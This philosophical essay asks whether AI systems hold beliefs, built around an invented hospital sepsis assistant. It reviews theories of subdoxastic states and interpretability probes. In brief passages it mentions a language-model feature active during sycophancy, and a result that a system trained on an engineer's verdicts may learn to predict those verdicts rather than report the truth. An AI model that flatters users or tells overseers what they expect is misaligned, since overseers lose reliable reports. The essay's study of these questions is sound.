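# Availability of concepts to the whole system as a criterion for attributing beliefs to artificial systems

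## What the question is and the terms it needs

Engineers and philosophers both attribute beliefs to computer systems, but they disagree about when these attributions are literally true. In philosophy, believing something means taking it to be the case. Most beliefs are ordinary, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and the word implies neither doubt nor long reflection. A machine can carry a good deal of information without people attributing beliefs to it. For example, a thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature of the room, but few people conclude that it believes the room is cold. One proposal is that a system has a belief only if the system itself uses the concepts (the reusable constituents of thoughts) that make up the belief, and only if the system as a whole can draw on them.

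In an invented example, a hospital runs an assistant with three parts. A neural network takes in a patient's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory values and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that tracks sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection. A rule orders blood tests whenever the number is above 0.8. A language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT, talks to the staff but cannot read the number. One night the number for the patient in bed 12 rises to 0.91, and the rule orders the tests. A nurse who has not seen the order asks the assistant whether the patient has sepsis, and the language model replies that it has no indication of it.

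Does the assistant believe that the patient has sepsis? The blood tests fit with its believing this, but they fit equally well with its only suspecting it. Its reply to the nurse fits with its not believing this, and the reply is hardly a lie, since the language model has no information to the contrary. One could say that a part of the assistant believes the patient has sepsis while the whole does not (a "level split"), but then one must explain what the whole lacks.

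*Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. A network outputs a confidence of 0.85 in a proposition, and a larger system containing the network treats the proposition as true because the figure exceeds 0.8. That larger system may then draw further inferences from the proposition or build models of its environment that presuppose it. The hospital assistant does neither, since only one rule uses its signal and that rule has only one effect.

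### Whose concept is it?

Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, and the concept that matters in the hospital is SEPSIS. This concept could belong to the person describing the machine, to a part of the machine, or to the whole machine.

The person describing the system has the concept. An engineer labelled the network's output "sepsis", and the label would be the same if the network had learned to detect something that usually accompanies sepsis, such as a flurry of laboratory requests from worried doctors. Descriptions of this kind are common in the technical literature. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes researchers who write that a card-playing program, SmartBot, can believe that one of its cards "has no valid value". That may be a good description of SmartBot, but the researchers supplied the concept of a valid value, and their sentence does not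 settle whether anything in the program corresponds to it.

The same distinction applies when researchers look inside a system. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses work that broke down the internal activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, many of which the researchers could name. One feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, so they named it "sycophancy". But as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it.

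A part of the machine may be a better candidate for having the concept. Suppose the engineers establish that the number depends on sepsis and not on the worried doctors, and that the network reaches it through internal states that respond to infection and to failing organs. Then there is some case for crediting the network with SEPSIS, or with a forerunner of it, though its grasp of the concept is doubtful at best. The case for the language model rests instead on its fluent use of the word. It can explain what sepsis is, list the signs and distinguish it from influenza, but it has none of the network's information about bed 12.

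For the assistant as a whole to have the concept SEPSIS, it seems the assistant must be able to use that concept both in talking and in ordering tests. Two unconnected items in separate components do not obviously meet this condition, even if an observer calls both of them "sepsis".

### The criterion

The criterion makes ownership by the whole system a condition of belief:

S believes that p only if the concepts in p are employed by S and available to S as a whole.

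Here S is the candidate believer and p is what S supposedly believes. S employs a concept if the concept helps cause what S does. An observer might detect the relevant information with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity, but this does not suffice to show that S employs the concept. A concept is available to S if S as a whole can draw on it. S might employ a concept that is not available to it, because the concept could affect what S does through one component without the rest of S being able to draw on it.

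The words "only if" make this condition necessary but not sufficient, so even if the criterion is correct, a system that passes it may still lack the belief. A doctor who wonders whether her patient has sepsis, or fears it, or supposes it for the sake of argument, uses the same concepts she would use in believing it, but she does not yet believe it. Chalmers makes the same point about machines. If the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active in a system, the system could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a supposition or a belief in the system. In the hospital example, the language model's command of SEPSIS might conceivably make the concept available to the whole assistant, and the assistant could still have no belief about the patient in bed 12.

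### Belief, proposition, concept, representation

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief is an attitude towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) also lists doubt, hope, fear, desire and intention as attitudes, and different people may hold different ones towards the same proposition. A person can have an attitude that is not currently active. For example, someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call an inactive belief like this dispositional and an active judgement occurrent.

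Some writers require less than this. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and treats whether AI systems have them as a largely empirical question. The sepsis signal is already a fair candidate for a belief under that definition. But the empirical facts about the hospital assistant are mostly settled, because its wiring is stipulated. People who agree about the wiring can still disagree about whether the assistant believes anything, because they disagree about how much belief requires.

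"Concept" is the most troublesome of the terms. Byrne, in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, lists some of its uses: the concept DOG may be a mental representation, a body of information about dogs, an ability to identify them, or the meaning of the word "dog". He adopts a thin notion, on which having the concept DOG is just believing something about dogs as such. It follows that anyone who believes that dogs bark has the concept DOG, which is an instance of the general principle behind the criterion. But the principle doesn't work as a test on Byrne's usage, because we would need to know that the assistant has beliefs about sepsis before we could credit it with the concept SEPSIS, and the test was supposed to tell us whether it has such beliefs.

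A usable test requires a notion of concept that one can check for independently, and the reusability of concepts helps provide one. On a standard view, propositions have concepts as their parts, so FEVER can recur in the thought that this patient has a fever and the thought that fevers are dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an example of internal states without such parts. An organism enters one state when P is true and another when P and Q are both true. Each state carries the right information, but the two have no structure in common. The sepsis signal may be like this. A number that rises when the patient has sepsis need not contain an element for the patient or one for sepsis, so it may give the assistant nothing to reuse in representing that the patient in bed 13 has a different infection.

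Philosophers disagree about whether propositions have parts. Some identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and that set contains no concepts. Anyone who prefers this view can keep the criterion, but must apply it to the concepts through which S represents p.

Representation requires less than belief. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity that correlates with some feature of the input. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that theories of representation have converged on two conditions: a state must carry information about a feature, and the system must use that information to guide further processing or behaviour. They add that a genuine representation must be capable of error. For example, if both flies and bees trigger a state in a frog, a theory should be able to count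 the responses to bees as errors, rather than conclude that the state represents flies-or-bees.

The sepsis signal does well by these standards because it carries information, the rule uses it, and it can be wrong. The same is arguably true of the magnet inside certain marine bacteria, which steers them towards deeper water and away from toxic oxygen. The philosopher Fred Dretske called this representation but denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs. Humans also have states that carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Stich coined the term "subdoxastic" for these states in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*.

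### How programs and networks store information

A rule-based program stores information as explicit formulas. Rosa gives the example of a diagnostic program, modelled on the early medical system MYCIN, which takes in formulas such as fever(x) and coughs(x) and puts out flu(x). The program contains a rule that a patient with such-and-such symptoms has flu, and one can find, read and delete that rule. The program may also pair a formula with a number, so that flu(a) stored with 0.9 records 90 per cent confidence that patient a has flu. Storing information explicitly makes it easy to locate, but does not settle whose concept FLU is, because the three letters would mean influenza to the programmer even if the rest of the program did nothing sensible with them.

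A neural network stores information in a different form. It has layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, in proportion to the weights, and passes a result, its activation, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A network can do the same job as the flu program without containing any formula. Whenever the activations of its first layer encode the symptoms, those of its last layer encode flu. Rosa is willing to say that the whole network contains the information that patients with those symptoms have flu, although only implicitly, in the weights. Chalmers locates a network's dispositional attitudes, if it has any, in the weights and its occurrent ones in the activations.

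Language models are very large networks of this type. They are first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and then trained further so that they can hold a conversation. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that such a model only predicts words, since the task that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system has come to do. The hospital assistant combines the two forms of storage. Its signal is an activation, whatever it has learned about sepsis in general is in the weights of its two networks, and its threshold is an explicit rule.

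### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that S believes that p if S has an inner representation with the content p and that representation is "deployed, or apt to be deployed" in the ways characteristic of belief (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This account leaves the most room for the criterion, because one can ask what parts an inner representation has and how much of the system it influences.

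Dispositionalists hold that to believe that p is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to reason and feel, as though p were true. They can accept the criterion only as a claim about how wide a range of these dispositions belief requires. On that reading, an assistant that orders tests as though a patient had sepsis, but talks as though there were no sign of it, would have too few of the dispositions to count as believing that the patient has sepsis.

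Interpretationists hold that S believes that p if ascribing the belief to S, together with other beliefs and desires, makes good sense of what S does. The criterion that concepts be available to the whole system has the smallest role on this view, since the interpreter's own concepts may be enough for a successful interpretation.

The difference matters for machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, observe that interpretationism and the behavioural versions of dispositionalism require no particular inner structure. They conclude that, on these accounts, a range of artificial systems could have beliefs, including some much simpler than any that produce language. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly evaluates belief ascriptions by how well they predict a model's behaviour, but it concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny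 that they are evidence of belief. Such a sceptic needs some further requirement for belief, and the availability criterion is a candidate.

Another option is to ask whether a system has what Chalmers calls "generalized propositional attitudes", rather than beliefs. These do not require a mind, and even a thermostat may have them. This concept is probably good enough for many engineering purposes, but it leaves open whether the thermostat, or the assistant, believes anything in the ordinary sense.

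### Four readings of "available"

What the criterion excludes depends mainly on what "available" means. It can mean that the system can combine the concept freely with its other concepts and use the results in reasoning and action. It can mean that the system's architecture sends the concept to many specialised processes at once, for example through a shared store that they can all read. It can also mean that the concept figures in a conscious state of the system, or that the system can represent or report, as its own, states that involve the concept.

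## How beliefs differ from information stored in one part of a mind

The criterion comes from work on human minds. People seem to store a good deal of information that they do not believe, although on a common view, believing something is just having it stored. In an example of that view from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that some astronomers no longer classify Pluto as a planet, and his new belief is the state of having that fact, or a representation of it, in memory. But a child who speaks fluent English has presumably stored something about English grammar, yet a grammar book would baffle her. In 1978 Stich tried to explain what beliefs have that states like the child's lack. He thought the cognitive psychologists of the time were ignoring the difference between such states and beliefs, and had given no good reason for doing so.

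### Three states that are not beliefs

Stich begins with the old point that people infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs but cannot infer all of them, because the chain of reasons would then be circular or endless. Descartes and his successors thought that the uninferred beliefs concern the believer's own mind, such as how things look to her. Some later philosophers added beliefs about the surroundings, such as the belief that a pig is nearby when one has just walked into view. On either account, states in the mind that are not themselves beliefs produce the uninferred beliefs, and Stich calls these states subdoxastic.

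One of Stich's examples is grammar. Suppose someone with no training in the subject learns the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" from a few sample sentences. He hears a new sentence and says it is grammatical. He presumably believes this but cannot explain how he reached the belief. Some mechanism must lead from the sound of the sentence to his verdict, and it plausibly uses stored information about the grammar of his language. Stich finds it intuitively obvious that the states storing this information are not beliefs.

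In another example, the vision researcher Béla Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, they saw the patch in front of or behind the other dots, depending on the direction of the shift. Since the dots were random, the only cue to depth was binocular disparity, the difference between the positions of matching points on the two retinas. The visual system must therefore register disparity, but the viewers could report only that some dots looked nearer than others.

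The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found the girl more attractive in the retouched photograph. They could not explain why, and most could not point to any difference between the pictures. Presumably some state in them registered the size of the pupils and affected their judgement.

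### Access and inferential integration

Stich thinks that beliefs have two features that these states lack. One is access to consciousness. An adult who believes that p will normally assent to p when asked, provided she is attentive and cooperative, and can also say whether she believes that p. Toddlers can often do the first but not the second. The adult will usually also have the conscious experience of the content coming to mind, even if she is paralysed or intends to lie.

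He means this as a claim about what would happen in a normal person under suitable conditions. That allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, as long as some mechanism blocks access the person would otherwise have. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature inaccessible to awareness, as stored grammar and measurements of disparity seem to be. Linguists would find the rules of grammar far easier to discover if speakers were conscious of them.

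Hess's photographs are a harder case, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Questions also bring to mind ordinary beliefs that people are not thinking about. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name, for example, recalls something she has believed all along. Stich thinks a question about the pupils would instead cause a new belief to form, perhaps with help from the subdoxastic state. But asking produces an answer in both cases, so access alone cannot justify calling one a recalled belief and the other a new one.

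He justifies this by the other feature, inferential integration. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help a person reach almost any other. People need not draw every valid inference, or only valid ones. Suppose one of Hess's subjects believes that the girl's earlobes are larger in one photograph. If he also believed that her pupils were larger in it, he might conclude that several of her features were larger. The state that registers her pupils doesn't lead him to this conclusion unless it first produces a belief about them.

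Stich's best-known illustration is about grammar again. Let r be a rule that a speaker's language mechanism in fact stores, and suppose she comes to believe the following:

If r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

Her mind now contains both r and the conditional, which together imply that Chomsky is seriously mistaken by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". But she does not draw this conclusion, because her reasoning cannot use the stored r as a premise. If a linguist then persuaded her that r, she would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even if the linguist were wrong and her language contained no such rule. The inference depends on whether she believes r. Stich suspects that speakers do not store rules in this form, so the example involves some pretence, but the format does not seem to affect the point.

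Subdoxastic states are also isolated in what can cause them. One such state carries the information that a certain dot falls slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than its counterpart does on the right. The visual system produces this state from the light reaching the eyes, and probably no belief could produce it. By contrast, someone could come to believe the same thing about the dot by trusting an expert or reading an instrument. The sepsis signal in the hospital assistant is isolated in both its effects and its causes. Its only effect is the order for blood tests, and its value would not change if a doctor told the language model that the patient in bed 12 definitely had sepsis.

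Thompson (2016) emphasises in *Believe It or Not* that integration is a matter of degree, so there will be borderline cases. He discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equal but show racial bias on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of automatic associations. The philosopher Tamar Gendler attributes the bias to a further type of state, "alief", which changes with habit and not with evidence. Thompson thinks the familiar categories are enough, and that either these people implicitly believe that the races are unequal or a subdoxastic state is driving their behaviour. To decide which, we would have to know how widely the state connects with their other beliefs and whether they could become aware of it. There may be no precise point at which the connections become wide enough for the state to count as a belief.

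### Harman's objection

In *Thought* (1973), the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a view on which much of this distinction disappears. Stich reconstructs his argument, which we can set out as follows:

1. People determine how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and this process is inference.
2. The inference begins with stimulations of the retina, because even the way things look is already a product of inference.
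3. Inference relates only beliefs to one another.
4. So stimulations of the retina are beliefs, and so are the states that the perceiver infers from them.

Harman supports the first premise by pointing out that we naturally describe computers as calculating and inferring, and that we naturally describe a perceiver the same way once we think of her as an information-processing device. If the argument is sound, it also counts against the criterion. The hospital's network goes from a patient's heart rate and temperature, through many intermediate states, to the number 0.91. If that process is inference, then each of those states is a belief, even if the rest of the assistant cannot use it.

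Stich largely accepts the first two premises, though not because of how we naturally talk. He treats the issue as an empirical question about whether the processes in perception closely resemble ordinary reasoning, and he thought the answer might well be yes. He rejects the third premise, arguing that finding inference deep in the visual system would show that inference can relate states that are not beliefs.

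Harman broadens the word "belief" to preserve a principle that Stich gives up in order to keep the word's ordinary meaning. Stich thinks this dispute may be about more than words, because the states we ordinarily call beliefs may differ psychologically from the other states Harman includes. If they do, broadening the word would only require us to invent another one for the narrower group. Stich also questions what the supposed beliefs are about. He argues that when light strikes someone's retina, she does not believe that her retina is being stimulated in a particular way, since most people know nothing about such things. Harman answers that the stimulations are representations that we cannot easily put into words.

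Stich thinks Harman needs this mysterious content only because he has assumed that the stimulations are beliefs. On that assumption, any sentence we used to express their content would credit the perceiver with a belief that she could not access and that was cut off from her other beliefs. Without it, we can describe the content in ordinary terms. On Stich's own account, a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting respect, such as its usual causes or some of its effects. The resemblance can be slight, and how much we should require depends on the purposes of the description. So an engineer could correctly report that a state represents sepsis without implying that anything believes there is sepsis. This reply to Harman seems right, but it doesn't explain why access and integration should go together. Stich raises this question at the end of his paper and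 suspects that the connection is no accident, but he has no explanation for it.

### The rat and the poison

Gareth Evans drew a similar distinction in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). A theory of meaning for a language has axioms about single words and ways of combining them, from which one can work out the meaning of every sentence. Evans considered whether competent speakers believe these axioms even if they could never state them, and argued that they do not. Wright retells his argument at length in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) and suspects that it is decisive.

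A rat that gets sick from eating something avoids that food afterwards. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this supposed belief shows only in the rat's avoiding the food. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may also warn her family about it or, if she hates them, serve it to them. She may swallow a little more of it each day to build up her tolerance, or take just enough to make herself ill and get out of an obligation. What she does depends on her other beliefs and her desires, and in Evans's phrase her belief is "at the service of" indefinitely many projects.

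Wright argues that calling the rat's state a belief adds nothing to the claim that the food made the rat ill and that the rat now avoids it. He adds that we would begin to have a use for the language of belief and desire if the rat moved some of the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and slipped some into the experimenter's tea.

A speaker's grasp of an axiom is like the rat's state in this respect. The information she has stored about a word only helps her form beliefs about the meanings of sentences containing that word. Evans writes, in a passage Thompson quotes, that such information is "not even potentially at the service of any other project of the agent". Wright thinks the speaker's state is even less like a belief than the rat's, because the rat at least wants to avoid distress, while no obvious desire explains why the speaker uses the axiom as she does.

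One might object that some perfectly good knowledge also serves few projects, such as John Campbell's example of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that we should consider how a person's behaviour would change if her other beliefs and desires were different, rather than count the projects she happens to have. Someone who knows how *Bleak House* ends could use this to win a bet or to spoil the book for a friend, even if she never does either. The requirement therefore concerns what a state could contribute to, so a list of what it has done so far will not settle whether a system meets it.

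Evans did think that speakers have something corresponding to the axioms. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 simple sentences. One theory of this language gives the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has an axiom for each name and each predicate, and one for combining them. Evans held that a speaker tacitly knows the second theory only if she has twenty separate states, one for each word, and each state helps to explain her understanding of ten sentences. Evidence for such states could come from her understanding a new sentence as soon as she had met its words in other sentences, or from an injury that made her lose one word and, at the same time, all ten sentences containing it.

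Wright doubts that facts of this sort favour the theory with an axiom for each word. He suggests that one could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a hypothesis about what causes the speaker to understand them. But if Evans is right, the twenty states are reusable parts that have causal effects, and the speaker still does not believe the axioms. So belief requires that the speaker can use a part outside the mechanism, and not just that the mechanism uses it repeatedly.

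Some philosophers deny that our knowledge of meaning is isolated in this way. In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of semantic facts and principles, and that this knowledge is part of their competence. If she is right, Evans chose a poor example of an isolated state, but this would not undermine what he says about the rat.

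### Concepts as a mark of belief

In papers from 1986 and 1989, Martin Davies added another mark of belief. Skidelsky (2007) calls it conceptualisation and examines it closely, as a critic, in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*. Nobody can believe that water is odourless without having the concepts WATER and ODOURLESS. But someone can be in a state that carries information about binocular disparity without having the concept of disparity, or even of a retina. Vision scientists describe what the state represents using concepts that the person in that state need not have.

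Davies thinks that the other two marks depend on this one, which would answer Stich's question about why they go together. He argues that access in the ordinary sense is a poor guide to belief, partly because there seem to be unconscious beliefs. We could add that some mechanism blocks access to them, but then we might have to count stored grammar as a blocked belief too. He also imagines a subdoxastic state that its owner feels as a twinge. Feeling it would not make it a candidate for belief. According to Davies, the content of a belief must be available to the believer for thought, and she needs the relevant concepts to think it.

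Skidelsky finds the twinge example unconvincing because it concerns the relation between subdoxastic states and experiences, and people can have experiences without forming beliefs from them. But the idea that access means availability for thought does not depend on that example. Davies also uses concepts to explain integration. The belief that death cap mushrooms are poisonous presumably combines readily with other beliefs about mushrooms and about poison because they share the same concepts. Davies explains what having a concept involves by using Evans's generality constraint, the condition that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F".

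### The argument for the criterion

Stich, Evans and Davies were writing about people, but we can combine their claims into an argument that applies to any candidate believer S:

1. If S believes that p, then S is in a state that can combine with S's other beliefs and desires, so as to produce new beliefs and serve many projects.
2. A state can combine with them in this way only if S can use the parts of p in other thoughts too.
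3. To be able to use the parts of p in other thoughts is to have the concepts that make up p.
4. So if S believes that p, S has the concepts that make up p.
5. The beliefs and desires with which the state must be able to combine are those of S as a whole, and not merely the states of one component.
6. So if S believes that p, then S employs the concepts that make up p, and they are available to S as a whole.

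The first step comes from Stich and Evans, and the third is roughly Davies's. The fifth is needed because the stored rule r presumably combines with other states inside the language mechanism. If those states could take the place of the speaker's beliefs, r would pass the test.

The argument supports "available" better than it supports "employed". A belief that someone has never had occasion to use has no effects, and perhaps the concepts in it have no effects as part of that belief either. So the last step should mean that S employs the concepts somewhere, in other thoughts if not in this one.

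The second step is the most open to doubt. Modus ponens treats p as a single unit, so it works just as well if p has no parts. A mind could derive many conclusions from a thousand beliefs with nothing in common, plus conditionals connecting them. Stich's example about Chomsky therefore doesn't show that integration requires concepts.

The best defence of the step is that people can reason about cases for which they have no conditional ready. Someone who believes that we should keep anything poisonous away from children can apply this belief to bleach, death caps and a berry she first heard of this morning. The mind made of blocks needs a separate conditional for each substance, and it has none for the new berry. The contrast resembles the one between Evans's two theories, one with 100 separate entries and the other with twenty reusable ones. People's ability to handle new cases makes the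 second step plausible where the range of combinations is open-ended. But over a fixed range of cases, a system with enough conditionals could do everything that a system with concepts does.

### Whether the marks draw a distinction of principle

Skidelsky argues that none of the three marks distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states in principle. She finds two standards for such a distinction in Davies's work. The stricter one requires a mark to be at least sufficient for classifying a state as a belief or as subdoxastic. The looser one requires only that a mark not classify as subdoxastic any state that is intuitively very different from the standard examples of subdoxastic states.

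Skidelsky argues that conceptualisation fails by both standards because of perceptual experience. People can see differences between shades of colour for which they may have no concepts, and a visual illusion persists even in someone who does not believe what she sees. For reasons like these, several philosophers, including Davies, hold that experiences have content that does not depend on the perceiver's concepts. If lacking concepts made a state subdoxastic, experiences would be subdoxastic. But seeing a chair is a conscious state of a person, quite unlike a measurement of light intensity early in visual processing. One could reply that Davies only wanted to separate propositional attitudes from information processing, not to classify experiences. Skidelsky answers that the looser standard would then be trivial and the stricter one would still not be met.

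Skidelsky seems to be right about this, but the criterion claims only that a state is not a belief if its owner lacks the concepts in it, not that every such state is subdoxastic. Experiences are consistent with this claim, since they are not beliefs either. A counterexample would have to be a belief whose owner lacked the concepts in it, and Skidelsky offers none. She herself remarks that philosophers agree on few things, but one of them is that belief requires concepts. Her objection does mean that we should be careful about what we conclude when a machine's state fails the criterion, because the state might be something like a perception rather than information stored in one component.

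Her objections to integration are more serious, because the argument's first step relies on integration. She takes them from Mark Richard's "What Isn't a Belief?" (1994). Suppose a woman believes that if Twain is asleep there is trouble, and that Clemens is asleep. The woman does not know that Twain is Clemens, so she does not conclude that there is trouble. Both states are beliefs, yet they fail to combine. Perhaps the stored r fails to combine with the conditional about Chomsky for a similar reason, because the mind represents r in a different way.

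However, if we tell the woman that Twain is Clemens, she will combine her two beliefs and draw the conclusion, whereas nothing we could tell the speaker would let her reason from the stored rule r. If we told her that r is true, she would be reasoning from a new belief, and the stored rule would contribute no more than before.

Richard's other objections depend on a broad notion of inference that covers causal mechanisms in general. Suppose a subdoxastic state causes a belief, and that belief leads to another. If the whole chain counts as one pattern of inference, the subdoxastic state seems as promiscuous as the beliefs. Richard also imagines a mechanism that makes someone believe that Finland has invaded Canada whenever she hears a sentence with a certain syntactic structure. We could describe her as applying modus ponens to a state about syntax. Skidelsky concludes that if such cases are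 good ones, integration cannot be the basis of the distinction.

These examples do show that Stich's talk of potential inferential connections is too loose by itself, since one can always imagine another causal connection. Evans's requirement is stricter. The woman in Richard's example has acquired one more fixed response, much as the rat did. She cannot use the information about syntax to correct a linguist or to wonder why this structure has anything to do with Finland. In the chain example, the later inferences start from what she believes rather than from what the subdoxastic state represents. So the first step of the argument should rest on how a belief's effects vary with the person's other beliefs and desires, rather than on how many effects it has.

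Skidelsky prefers the distinction between the personal and the subpersonal, which goes back to Daniel Dennett's work of 1969. Beliefs and experiences belong to the person, whereas early vision and grammatical processing belong to subsystems. We explain what people do by what they want and believe, and we explain a subsystem by breaking its capacity down into simpler ones. The distinction is close to the requirement that concepts be available to the whole system. It works well enough for human beings because we usually know who the person is before we ask what she believes. With the hospital assistant, we also have to ask whether there is any whole to which a belief could belong.

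### If propositions have no parts

The argument is stated in terms of the parts of p, but p has no parts of this kind if propositions are sets of possible worlds. On this view, to believe that p is to rule out the worlds in which p is false. Suppose someone believes that the stew contains death caps and that anything containing death caps is poisonous. Each belief rules out some worlds, and the stew is poisonous in all the worlds that remain. This explains how the two beliefs lead to the conclusion without mentioning any part they share, so the second step of the argument no longer looks compelling.

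But the explanation makes reasoning too easy. If a single set of worlds captured all the information in a speaker's mind, anyone who stored r and believed the conditional would automatically believe that Chomsky was mistaken. Defenders can reply that the stored r is not one of the speaker's beliefs, but then they must explain why not. Alternatively, they can divide the mind into compartments with separate bodies of belief, an option Thompson describes, citing David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. Each body of belief may be coherent even if the person fails to combine what she believes in one with what she believes in another. On a permissive version, the stored r and the sepsis signal could each be a belief in a very small compartment.

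To avoid that result, one has to require that the information guide more than one narrow activity. This preserves the part of the criterion that requires the information that p to be available to S as a whole, whether or not S has the concepts we would use to express it. To get back to the original version, one would have to show that S represents p with concepts and not, for instance, with something more like a map.

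The two versions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the hospital's engineers let every component read the sepsis signal. When the signal is high, one component orders blood tests, another moves the patient closer to the nurses, and another postpones surgery, each taking into account the assistant's other information and goals. But no component can represent that a different patient has sepsis, or that sepsis is dangerous. The information about bed 12 is now widely available, so the weaker version no longer rules out attributing to the assistant the belief that this patient has sepsis. The original version still does, because the assistant has no concept SEPSIS that it could use in any other thought.

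## When a system employs a concept

In the hospital example, we know by stipulation which components can read the sepsis signal. With a real neural network, researchers have to find out what information the activations carry and what effect it has. Information about sepsis could be present in a system in at least three ways.

Information in a system may be merely decodable, meaning that an outsider could read it from the system's internal states. For example, if two laboratories analyse the hospital's blood samples on slightly different machines, someone might be able to tell from the network's activations which laboratory handled a sample, even if nothing the assistant does depends on this. Information may also be causal, as the sepsis signal is when it triggers the blood tests. In the most demanding case, a concept is part of a state that functions as a belief. SEPSIS would meet this standard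 if the system treated a state containing it as true and could combine that state with its other beliefs and goals.

Merely decodable information does not make a concept employed, and even a number with effects may contain nothing reusable.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers use probes to test whether information is decodable. To build one for truth, they label a large number of sentences "true" or "false", run each one through a language model and record the activations at one layer, which form a long list of numbers, h. They then fit a small classifier to these lists. A common version computes

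probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the researchers then test the probe on new sentences. The probe never receives the sentences themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

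A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information correlated with the labels, but the model might not use that information. To test for use, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or the state of the board. Probes could recover which squares held black or white pieces. Chalmers reports that changing the activation pattern for a black piece on square e4 into the pattern for a white one led the network to make moves that suited the altered board. Such experiments need a control, usually a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance might affect the output.

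### Sepsis or transfer?

Suppose the hospital's engineers test the sepsis signal on the records of 1,000 past patients. Sepsis often leads to a transfer to intensive care, so the two usually go together:

| | Transferred | Not transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 300 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 30 | 650 |

In 950 of the records, the patient either had sepsis and was transferred or did not have sepsis and was not transferred. In the other 50, the patient had sepsis or was transferred, but not both. If the signal actually tracks transfer, perhaps because staff take more measurements from patients they are about to move, it gives the right answer about sepsis in all of the 950 records and the wrong answer in all of the 50. It therefore scores 95 per cent as a sepsis detector.

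The wrong signal can even get the higher overall score. A signal that tracked sepsis but made random errors in 6 per cent of cases would score only 94 per cent on the full set. It would still be right on about 47 of the 50 records that matter.

Intervening on the signal would not reveal the problem either. If the engineers raise the number by hand, the rule orders blood tests whether the number tracks sepsis or transfer. This shows that the number has effects, but to find out what it is about, the engineers need to check patients who have sepsis but were not transferred, or who were transferred without having sepsis. Until they do, the label "sepsis" reflects the concept the engineers had in mind, and the network may be using a different one or none at all.

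Something similar happened with probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" with high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is roughly chance and shows that the probes had not been detecting truth in general.

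Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probes of a network trained on Othello give very different results when researchers classify the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network may divide up the board differently from the people studying it.

Checking the 50 records would rule out TRANSFER, but not every other rival. If doctors supplied the diagnoses, the signal might track what a doctor would write in the record. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. Even if every verdict is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdicts rather than to report whether the code is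 correct. The difference would show only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers training methods that do not favour one fully capable system over another. It establishes that these methods may produce the wrong system, but not how often they will.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a state inside a language model belief-like. They look for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true, false or likely to some degree, and uses the tag to determine what it writes. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser extent.

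Accuracy requires what we decode from the state to be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. This excludes states that bear little relation to the facts. However, researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth.

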